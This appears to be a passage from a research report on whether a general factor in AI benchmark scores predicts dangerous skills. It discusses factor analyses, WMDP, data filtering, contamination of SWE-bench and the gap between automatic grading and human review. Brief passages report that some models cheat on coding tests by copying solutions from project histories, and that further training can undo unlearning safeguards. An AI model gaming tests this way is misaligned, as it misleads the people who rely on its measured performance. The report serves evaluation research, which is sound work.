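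| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | One general factor |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | First component 90%, or 77% without the trend over time |

Ruan and colleagues also showed that the first component is useful for prediction. Within each family of models, it rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. They could also predict GPT-4's performance on multi-step tasks from scores on simple benchmarks, after fitting the relationship only to models weaker than GPT-3.5.

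The figures in the table still vary widely, even within one organisation. Epoch found that fifteen benchmarks correlate at 0.73, which should give a first component that explains about 75% of the variance, but its component analysis found about half. The two analyses covered different benchmarks and models and treated missing scores differently.

### Choice of tests and missing scores

Burnell and colleagues probably found three factors because of the tasks they included. Several of the tasks measured how well a model predicts ordinary text, as perplexity does. Training models to follow instructions correlated negatively with text prediction (−0.50) but positively with reasoning (0.44). A single factor can't describe two abilities that the same training step pushes in opposite directions. Most later studies don't test text prediction, so they would not detect this split. The three factors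 also correlated with one another (0.22 to 0.51), so there could still be a weaker general factor behind all three. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model fitted the data rather poorly, as they expected with only 29 AI models.

The *ADELE technical blog* uses the contrast between three factors and one to argue that such analyses need tests covering most of the relevant abilities. Krakauer's data give a small example of how much one test can change the result. With five tests, his first component explained 90% of the variance. With a sixth, a harder general-knowledge test called MMLU-Pro, that share works out at about 62%, though only nine models had complete scores. Scores on MMLU-Pro had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on HumanEval, a programming test. With so few models, this may be chance.

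Epoch's more varied set of benchmarks produced a possible second component. Tests in which a model operates a computer or completes office tasks have positive weights on this component, while tests of vision and advanced mathematics have negative weights. An Epoch employee recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Epoch calls the component borderline significant and thinks it reflects Anthropic's priorities.

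Haznitrama and colleagues confirmed the general factor, then looked for abilities it misses using adapted versions of tests that psychologists use to measure specific mental abilities in people. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one. On the hard version with images, several models scored close to zero even though they could see all their past moves, while eleven people who had to remember theirs averaged 0.88 out of 1. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the images. A general factor that comes mainly from text benchmarks would not reveal a weakness like this.

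The choice of models also matters, because public leaderboards are full of near-copies made by slightly adjusting an existing model. Ilić and Gignac removed the most similar models from their set of 3,862, leaving 591, though two less strict filters gave much the same results. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 models from one such leaderboard. They warn that the scores contain substantial noise, so it is unclear when a higher rank reflects a better model.

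Missing scores are another source of disagreement. Ruan and colleagues had to fill in less than 1% of their table, so how they did it hardly mattered. Epoch had many more gaps, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, giving the closest ones more weight. This method assumes that a model behaves like its neighbours, so it can hide the model's unusual strengths and would tend to make the general factor look stronger. Krakauer used only models with complete scores, which avoided guessing but left him with 19 of his 39 models.

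### Models from different years

Scores on different benchmarks correlate more strongly when the sample mixes old and new models. Epoch gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

The effect can produce a general factor by itself. Suppose that skill in mathematics is unrelated to skill in hacking among models from the same year, and that each year's scores on each test have a standard deviation of about 10 points. Over three years, the average on both tests rises from 20% to 50% to 80%. If each year has the same number of models, the yearly rise contributes a variance of 600 to each test and the differences within a year contribute 100. The two tests then correlate at 600/700, or 0.86.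 A researcher with only the pooled data would see a strong general factor, even though mathematics scores don't predict hacking scores among models from the same year.

Krakauer estimated how much of the real general factor comes from this effect. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. Release date accounted for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. Removing the trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between the five tests remained positive, averaging 0.71.

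Most of the general factor therefore survived, though 77% is only a rough estimate. If progress sped up or slowed down, subtracting a straight-line trend may leave some of the trend in the data. Newer models may also score higher because their general ability is greater, in which case the correction removes part of what it was meant to measure. The corrected figure is still better for comparing models released at about the same time, because the pooled figure partly reflects the rise in every score over the years. The same caution applies to the 85% match between Epoch's index and time horizons, since both rise with release date.

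Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from April to September 2024, and 64% among later models. He attributes the fall to developers specialising, with some building models that reason at length and others relying more on stored knowledge.

The evidence for a fall is weak. The 64% comes from four models, which Krakauer says is too few for a statistical test. On five tests, the share fell from 92% in the first period to 77% in the second, with seven models in each. Part of the fall may reflect the shorter second period. Krakauer says both periods are too short for the trend over time to explain it, but the first lasted about a year, and he estimates that scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by 34 points a year. When he instead added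 models one at a time and kept all the earlier ones, the first component's share on the four tests never dropped below 90%.

He also finds signs of trade-offs between skills. After he removed the first component from the five tests, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. That is close to what the arithmetic alone would produce, because removing the first component from five equally correlated tests always leaves every pair with a correlation of exactly −1/4. Individual pairs may be more informative. Competition mathematics and GPQA still correlated at 0.59, which suggests that they share some reasoning ability beyond the general factor.

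### Whether the scale has equal steps

A single factor can rank models, but claims about the speed of progress also need a scale on which every step is the same size. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise in the ECI from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

Gregory Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals. In the ECI, the logistic curve sets the size of the steps. With a slope of 1, an increase in score from 27% to 50% is worth one unit and an increase from 50% to 88% is worth two. Another curve would give different sizes, and the data give little reason to prefer one over the other. Lewis notes that when Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted the scores about equally well.

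He accepts that using another common curve would give broadly similar results. The more important assumption is that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, differing only in difficulty and slope. If benchmarks can follow curves of different shapes, the scores still show which model is ahead, but no longer by how much.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was perhaps twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people were less impressed by the later one. They suggested that the many releases in between had made GPT-5 seem less of a leap, or that sparse data had made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis thinks the sizes of the jumps come mostly from the modelling assumptions, so there is no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

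Lewis is also concerned that the tests change along with the models. The ECI shows progress speeding up in 2024, when models that reason at length appeared. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks these models do best, came out at about the same time. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, on average. If the mix of tests has shifted towards the new models' strengths, that shift could explain some of the acceleration.

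METR's time horizons also show faster progress from 2024, but they may not be independent confirmation, because they may share a flaw with the ECI. METR's task set combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and Lewis points out that the acceleration begins roughly where the longer tasks take over. He calls the evidence for a shared flaw far from conclusive, because the same steeper slopes would appear if newer benchmarks separate models better and the ECI has allowed for that correctly.

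Time horizons have a true zero and a natural unit, but equal increases in time horizon don't necessarily mean equal increases in capability. Lewis cites 50% time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to the time horizon, that update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so steady growth in the ECI would appear as exponential growth in the time horizon.

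Lewis advises asking narrower questions where possible. For cybersecurity he would look at incidents, insurance premiums and newly found software flaws alongside test scores.

His objection matters less for some uses of the ECI than for others. Rescaling the index doesn't change whether a model has passed a given point, as long as the order stays the same. Predicting when a future model will reach that point is harder, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another, so extending a straight line on each gives two different dates.

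## Whether the general factor reaches dangerous skills

General benchmark scores can indicate danger only if threat-relevant skills rise with them. Microsoft's framework, in the version Stelling and colleagues quote, relies on this link. The company first tests its most advanced models on general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, which it regards as precursors to high-risk capabilities. The benchmarks at this stage have to be hard, with the best models typically scoring below 70%. A deeper assessment then rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical risk. The first stage could miss a model that gained a dangerous skill while its general scores stayed flat.

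### Hazardous knowledge and general capability

The strongest evidence for a link comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. It used principal component analysis to turn 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, language, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score per model. It then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, including WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

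Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that higher means safer. A model that answers more of WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge correctly therefore gets a lower score, and the correlations they report between WMDP scores and general capability are negative. The table below reverses the sign for WMDP, so a positive number means that more capable models tend to answer more of its questions correctly.

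| Test | Rank correlation with capability | Rank correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.777 | 0.772 |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −0.314 | −0.152 |

The first component captured 70.8% of the variance in the 12 capability tests, so a typical test should correlate with the capability score at about √0.708, or 0.84. All three parts of WMDP have correlations close to that. Statistically, WMDP resembles another general exam, so a forecaster could predict its scores fairly well from general ones. The link doesn't extend to everything developers call safety. More capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions.

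However, this correlation is between two proxies. WMDP is a multiple-choice test, as are several of the tests behind the capability score, so some of the correlation may come from the shared format. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) also objects that WMDP mainly measures what a model has learned, not whether it can carry out a procedure. The sample also mixed very weak models with strong ones, which raises correlations just as mixing old and new models does. Ren and colleagues list capability scores from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

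### The effect of model size

Hazardous knowledge in biology correlated even more closely with training compute than with capability. Compute might therefore explain the whole link, if models trained with more of it simply know more about everything. A partial correlation gives a rough check. It estimates how closely capability (c) and hazardous knowledge (h) agree among models that had the same training compute (f):

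r(c,h given f) = [r(c,h) − r(c,f) × r(h,f)] / √[(1 − r(c,f)²) × (1 − r(h,f)²)]

Ren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.965 between capability and compute for base models and describe the correlation for chat models as similarly strong. Using 0.965 gives partial correlations of −0.04 for biology, 0.07 for chemistry and 0.24 for cybersecurity. Compute estimates are available for only 21 of the chat models, so none of these partial correlations is distinguishable from zero.

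The calculation combines figures from different sets of models, and its result is sensitive to the correlation between capability and compute. If that correlation were 0.90, the biology figure would be 0.31. But the calculation shows that the well-known correlation leaves an important case open. If two models used the same compute and one has a better general score because its developer trained it more cleverly, the 2024 data can't show whether that model also has more knowledge of hazardous biology.

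Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that size misleads the usual methods in a similar way. Factor analysis ignores size, so the general factor it finds is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Ruan and colleagues' method, which uses principal components to predict performance on new tasks, ignores measurement error, so it fits the quirks of particular benchmarks. Kearns combines the two approaches in a structured capabilities model:

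size → capabilities → scores, with measurement error

Kearns fitted a statistical model to results from a public leaderboard. The statistical model allows a language model's size to raise several capabilities at once, but estimates each capability separately. The single dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated capabilities predicted scores on new benchmarks better than Ruan and colleagues' method did.

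Model size explained only part of the correlation between tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu 2026) reports that when Kearns subtracted the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Models that do unusually well for their size on one test therefore tend to do so on others.

Zhu ran a similar analysis on a leaderboard from July 2026. Developers of leading models mostly don't publish parameter counts, so he adjusted for release date, which accounted for about half the variance in the first factor. One factor was enough, by the standard statistical rules, for the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. But when he hid one benchmark and predicted it from the rest, three factors did better than one. The improvement was only about 4% of a benchmark's variance, and it reversed when he used prediction methods based on decision trees.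 None of the 12 benchmarks tests hazardous knowledge or skill at attacks, but the result suggests that a single index can pass the usual statistical checks and still leave out information that would help forecasters predict a new skill.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the WMDP calculation on the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The nearest study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), compared a combined score on two general exams, MMLU and GPQA, with scores on benchmarks for the safety of AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. The safety benchmarks measure whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour, resists hidden instructions or goes along with harmful tasks, so the study concerns conduct more than dangerous knowledge.

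It does show that such correlations are unstable in small samples. Among the first seven models, those that scored better on one measure of recognising unsafe behaviour tended to do worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 is more reliable than a sample of seven, but repeating their analysis on only a few leading models would prove little.

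The lack of a repetition is probably due to how developers publish results. According to *FUSE* (2026), tests of dangerous capabilities tend to cover a single capability or a single developer's models, or to appear as separate measurements that nobody can combine into one profile. The reason is not that every model now gets full marks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives current models' scores on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions as 58.6% to 78.2%.

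The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has made a better comparison possible. It runs models from nine companies through more than a dozen biology evaluations in identical configurations, and combines the scores into a Bio Capabilities Index by the same method as the ECI. The evaluations include the VCT, which tests practical virology, and newer ones in which a model works as an agent. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, the speaker said trends in other domains "seem to be lining up with bio". That supports a link, though some of the match could again reflect all scores rising over time.

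For hacking, the comparison is partly circular because the ECI already includes two hacking tests, Cybench and ExploitBench, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. A researcher testing whether general ability predicts hacking would first have to remove those tests.

A four-axis version of the ECI, published in 2026, gives some idea of how hazardous knowledge relates to other abilities. It scores each model on four abilities instead of one and gives each benchmark a separate weight for each ability. WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and GPQA fell on an axis for scientific knowledge and reasoning. Benchmarks that set models long tasks defined a separate axis for agentic capabilities. The other two axes covered abstract puzzles and older question-answering tests.

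This version also includes human scores, with specialists getting about 43% on WMDP's chemistry questions and the best model about 81%. Chemists can do laboratory work that no one has shown models can do, so the test must mostly measure breadth of recall. If the four axes are right, a general score may predict hazardous knowledge well but miss differences in the ability to carry out a long plan, which an attack would also require.

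The four axes are uncertain because only 6% of the possible scores exist. Repeated runs of the analysis found the same axes only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-axis version. But including human test-takers probably helped separate the axes, since people find the abstract puzzles easy and the science questions hard, while the reverse is true for many models.

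### The deep and contingent readings

Correlations alone can't show whether a dangerous skill would improve if nobody worked on it. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can improve a model only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work, and developers improve all of these abilities because customers want models that can do many things.

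A simple equation, which is not Epoch's, shows why the two are hard to tell apart:

yearly gain in a skill = t × g + s

Here g is the yearly gain in general ability, t is the share of it that transfers to the skill, and s is the gain from work aimed at that skill. In the deep world, t is close to 1 and s is close to 0, while in the contingent world, t is close to 0 and nearly all the gain comes from s. If general ability and a particular skill both rise by 10 points a year, that fits both worlds. Comparing developers doesn't help much to tell them apart, because a company with more money and data can do more of the separate work on every skill, so its models will lead on most tests in either world.

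The two worlds lead to different outcomes for a skill that nobody trains or sells, where s is zero. In the deep world, the skill would keep rising with general ability, and a forecaster could use the ECI to predict it. In the contingent world, it would stay roughly flat.

Few dangerous skills are that isolated from commercial ones. Companies pay for models that find flaws in software and for models that help with drug research. On the contingent reading, a dangerous skill should improve along with the most similar commercial skill, while steps with no commercial counterpart should lag behind. Getting around controls on restricted supplies might be one of those steps.

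Epoch's own evidence, from the second component in its benchmark data, slightly favours the contingent reading. This component, which Epoch calls "Claudiness", separates Anthropic's models from OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and without a similar investment in advanced mathematics, its models were not exceptional at it. Epoch thinks developers' spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, may be better evidence, but this is also inconclusive because training on one industry's tasks might improve performance on others. There are precedents for both narrow and general gains. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person and could do nothing else, while early language models overtook many specialised systems after being trained only to predict text from the internet.

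Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, looked like a good test case. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the skill emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* likewise reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests instead that the gains came from targeted reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Only Anthropic has the training records that could settle this.

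The UK AI Security Institute drew a more cautious conclusion from its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute said that if hacking skill is a by-product of broader gains, further increases could follow quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* left out the "if" and reported that the institute sees hacking skill as a by-product of broader gains.

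Even if Anthropic's account is right, it doesn't establish the deep reading. Finding and exploiting software flaws is close to ordinary programming, so the contingent reading also predicts that heavy investment in coding would improve this skill. The evidence for the deep reading would be much stronger if training on code had produced a similar jump in laboratory biology.

### Separating general and dangerous skill on purpose

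Developers can also weaken the correlation deliberately, for example by keeping hazardous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Their strictest filter discarded every training document that contained two or more of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version passed some of the suspect documents to a second program, which restored the harmless ones.

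The model trained on unfiltered data reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. The filtered models had little of this knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models still lacked much of this knowledge even after the researchers trained them for 10,000 further steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

Two models can therefore have the same general score and very different WMDP scores. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only one thing. It rules out an extreme version of the deep reading, in which general ability is enough to produce specialised knowledge. A milder version remains possible. The filter removed facts but left the general ability to work with them, so the filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search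 tool.

The fall in WMDP scores may also exaggerate how much hazardous knowledge the filter removed. The filter's list of terms came from documents that WMDP's developers had assembled, so the filter suited the test unusually well. The models may have kept hazardous knowledge that WMDP does not cover.

A second approach, unlearning, removes or suppresses knowledge after a model has learned it. A related method, circuit breaking, retrains the model so that harmful text no longer triggers the internal activity it used to. O'Brien and colleagues report that further training can undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps. A low WMDP score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could get from a model they can download and retrain. None of the defences they tested, including filtering, withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

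Developers can also confine hazardous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training and delete those parameters before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that this can produce two versions of a model, one that keeps the knowledge, for trusted users, and one without it. The two versions could have nearly identical general scores, so a forecaster would need to know which one a published score came from and whether the other had leaked.

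Conversely, specialised training can raise a dangerous skill while general ability stays low. The clearest examples are models of proteins or DNA, which can be powerful tools for biology but can't be tested on most of the benchmarks in the ECI. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left certain viral genomes out of its training data. According to the protein study, retraining Evo 2 on those genomes improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. A general index would not have shown this improvement. Nobody knows how well the model would have done if the genomes had been included from the start.

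If most companies filter their data, the average model may become less dangerous than its general score suggests. But an attacker needs only one model with the skill, and could choose an unfiltered one or retrain a mediocre one to specialise in it. A forecast of harm should therefore be based on the most dangerous model that attackers can get, which may be much more dangerous than is typical for its general score.

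### A test that would separate the readings

Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark whose questions models have not seen in training, and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. A strong correlation would favour the deep reading. But outsiders don't know what developers train on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract attention, so a list of well-known unusual benchmarks would make models look less general than they are.

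Epoch AI has since released a benchmark that might provide a test. EBR-bench, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July, uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, and early results suggest that they struggle to. The relevant evidence is whether models with higher general ability do better, and by how much, since a hard enough test would produce low scores in the deep world too. Epoch AI plots each model's score against the ECI, next to the score that the index would predict. This is the right comparison, especially among models from the same few months.

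An experiment would be more convincing than a correlation, and developers could already run one. They could take a model before and after a stage of training that contains only mathematics and programming, and give both versions the same private tests of virology and hacking. Transfer is the gain on the untrained skill divided by the gain on the trained ones, with all gains measured on a common scale. A value near 1 for virology would mean that the general factor reaches it without specific training, and a value near 0 would mean that virology has to be trained separately. Hacking would probably show more transfer than virology in either case, because it is closer to programming, so developers would need both tests. They would also have to repeat the experiment on several models, because transfer could change as models improve.

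## Why scores can rise faster than real-world skill

A model's benchmark score can rise without an equal gain in skill. Test answers leak into training data, tests contain errors, developers train models on tasks similar to those in the tests, automated graders pass work that people would reject, and some models cheat. The best measurements of these problems come from programming, where researchers can compare test results with what software developers accept. These measurements are directly relevant to whether AI can speed up AI research, which involves a lot of programming, but they apply to biological weapons only by analogy.

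### Shifted levels and distorted trends

A score that overstates skill can still support a forecast. Suppose that

score = skill + gap

If a benchmark score overstates real-world skill by a constant amount, the score is always too high but rises as fast as skill does. A forecaster can measure the gap once and subtract it from later scores. If the gap grows, the score rises faster than skill, and a correction measured this year will be too small next year.

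For time horizons, the gap between measured and real skill is a ratio. Suppose a test overstates horizons fourfold, and the measured and real horizons both double every six months. Real skill is then always two doublings, or one year, behind the test, and a forecaster can correct any predicted date by adding a year. Now suppose the test is accurate today, but the measured horizon doubles every six months and the real one every twelve. A target eight doublings away will take eight years instead of the predicted four, and one sixteen doublings away will take sixteen instead of eight, so adding a fixed number of years no longer corrects the forecast. Detecting this error takes at least two comparisons with real performance, using models released at different times.

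### Contamination and faulty tests

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, where contamination and faulty tests were connected. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug that developers had already reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. Hidden tests then check whether the model's fix works and whether it breaks anything else.

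OpenAI chose the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points to a higher figure. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details missing from the instructions, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one problem described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three.

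These faults make scores too low because the tests reject correct work. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that relied on skill alone could hardly score above 84%. That ceiling may help explain why the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a forecaster could have been wrong to conclude from the small gain that skill was improving more slowly.

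A model can pass such tests if it remembers the solution from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the instructions did not ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced that setting. OpenAI does not say how many of the 31 solutions came from memory, but if all of them did, contamination added about 6 points to GPT-5.2's score, as much as the best score had gained in those six months.

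To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task in some cases. Google's model did so for one task given only its identifier.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training, which would make progress look faster than it was. This is plausible because newer models learn from more recent copies of the internet, which contain more discussion of the benchmark. But the three audited models were about the same age, so the audit doesn't show how fast contamination grew. If every generation of models had seen the same share of the answers, contamination would mostly have raised all their scores by a similar amount, with little effect on the trend.

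OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

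Most of these faults again lower scores, but tests that check too little raise them by letting incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. Another 23% to 25% or so of the tasks are broken, mostly because of strict tests and poor instructions. A model that failed all of these would score at most 77%, but the best models reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some. They may have guessed what the tests required, or found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

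A fixed set of broken tasks mostly shifts all models' scores up or down together, since every model faces the same ones. But if newer models get better at passing broken tasks without getting better at programming, scores rise faster than skill. This could explain some of the 57-point rise on SWE-Bench Pro, but the audit gives no estimate of how much.

Contamination may also affect METR's time horizons. Witkin's critique *Against the METR graph* notes that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the main source of METR's original task set, have public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used. Of those 35, eleven had public solutions, and in ten more the tasks themselves were public. Memorised answers would raise scores on some tasks and not others. This could distort a time horizon, which depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the leaked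 tasks were mostly long ones, the horizon could rise a lot while the average score rose only a little. Witkin shows that contamination is a risk but does not measure its effect.

### Training on tasks that a program can grade

Models can also improve at a kind of test without having seen its questions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program decides which of the model's attempts at practice tasks earn a reward. Any task that a program can grade can serve as practice, including tasks very similar to those in a benchmark. METR researchers have pointed out that an automatically graded test will therefore overstate real-world performance at least somewhat unless it is more realistic than the practice tasks that AI developers build, which is hard to achieve.

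METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that models trained this way will do better on work a program can grade than on work it can't, such as writing clear documentation. The gains on gradable work may be real, but as in Cronbach and Meehl's coaching example, the important question is whether they carry over to other work.

Of all the causes of overstatement, training on gradable tasks gives the clearest reason to expect a distorted trend. If developers put more effort into this training each year, gradable skills should pull further ahead of the rest. But the gap could also close. METR notes that AI models might become good enough at judging untidy or subjective work to provide the rewards for training on it.

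The effect of training on dangerous skills depends on what a program can check. A program can tell whether an attack on a practice computer system worked, so training on those results could improve hacking skill itself. Because a program can't easily tell whether a novice has carried out a laboratory procedure properly, scores on biology questions are probably more likely than hacking scores to rise faster than the practical skill.

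### Automatic and human grading

Researchers can measure part of this gap by having people judge work that a program has also graded. METR took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which the projects' developers had completed in 20 minutes to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simple harness, passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found that none was ready to use as it stood.

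Four of the 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated very roughly that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of these four, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers took per task. Passing therefore meant that the model had done much of the work, but not all.

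The tasks don't seem to have been unusually hard. The same model succeeded on about half of METR's ordinary benchmark tasks that took a person around an hour. That is similar to its 38% success rate on these tasks, which averaged 1.3 hours. The big difference appeared only when people graded the work.

In a later, larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written repairs to 95 problems. The repairs came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each one. Maintainers can disagree about what counts as good code, so METR also showed them 47 human-written repairs that the projects had adopted. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

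Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic pass rate (standard error 2.7). They would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests. The gap appeared in all three projects, which is strong evidence that automatic grading raises the level of scores.

The evidence that automatic scoring distorts the trend is much weaker. The automatic score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art when released, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the acceptance rate rose faster than the automatic score.

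Even a real difference in points would not necessarily mean that the link was weakening. Across the five models, the pass rate averaged about 56% and the adjusted acceptance rate about 32%, or 57% of the pass rate. The pass rate rose by about 28 points a year. If acceptance had always been 57% of the pass rate, forecasters could have multiplied every score by 0.57 without their error growing over time. Acceptance would still have risen by only 16 points a year, 12 fewer than the pass rate. That difference is slightly larger than the one METR found.

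METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons. The ratios in the table come from the rounded horizons.

| Model | Horizon, automatic tests | Horizon, maintainers' decisions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
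| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is overstated by a factor of about seven. If horizons double every four months, a constant sevenfold overstatement makes forecasts about 11 months too early. Forecasters can correct for a constant ratio, but not for one that keeps growing. Across models, the ratio rises from 2 to 20 and then falls to 6. GPT-5's ratio is so large partly because its code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models. METR warns against reading a trend into these figures because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths and many of the estimates are extrapolations.

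These results are not an upper limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompts and tools could solve many of the remaining problems. The gap may help explain why experienced developers worked more slowly with AI help in a METR trial in early 2025, though METR's *Progress Report* (2026) suggests that newer models speed them up.

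The maintainers' standard is also stricter than some dangerous uses require. They rejected some repairs for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, which would matter little to an attacker who needs a program to work once. They rejected others for not fixing the fault or for breaking something else, which would also matter to an attacker. The overall gap therefore probably overstates how much automatic tests exaggerate skill at cyberattacks.

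### Tidy tasks

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most real work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Real work more often depends on other people and on knowing what happened before.

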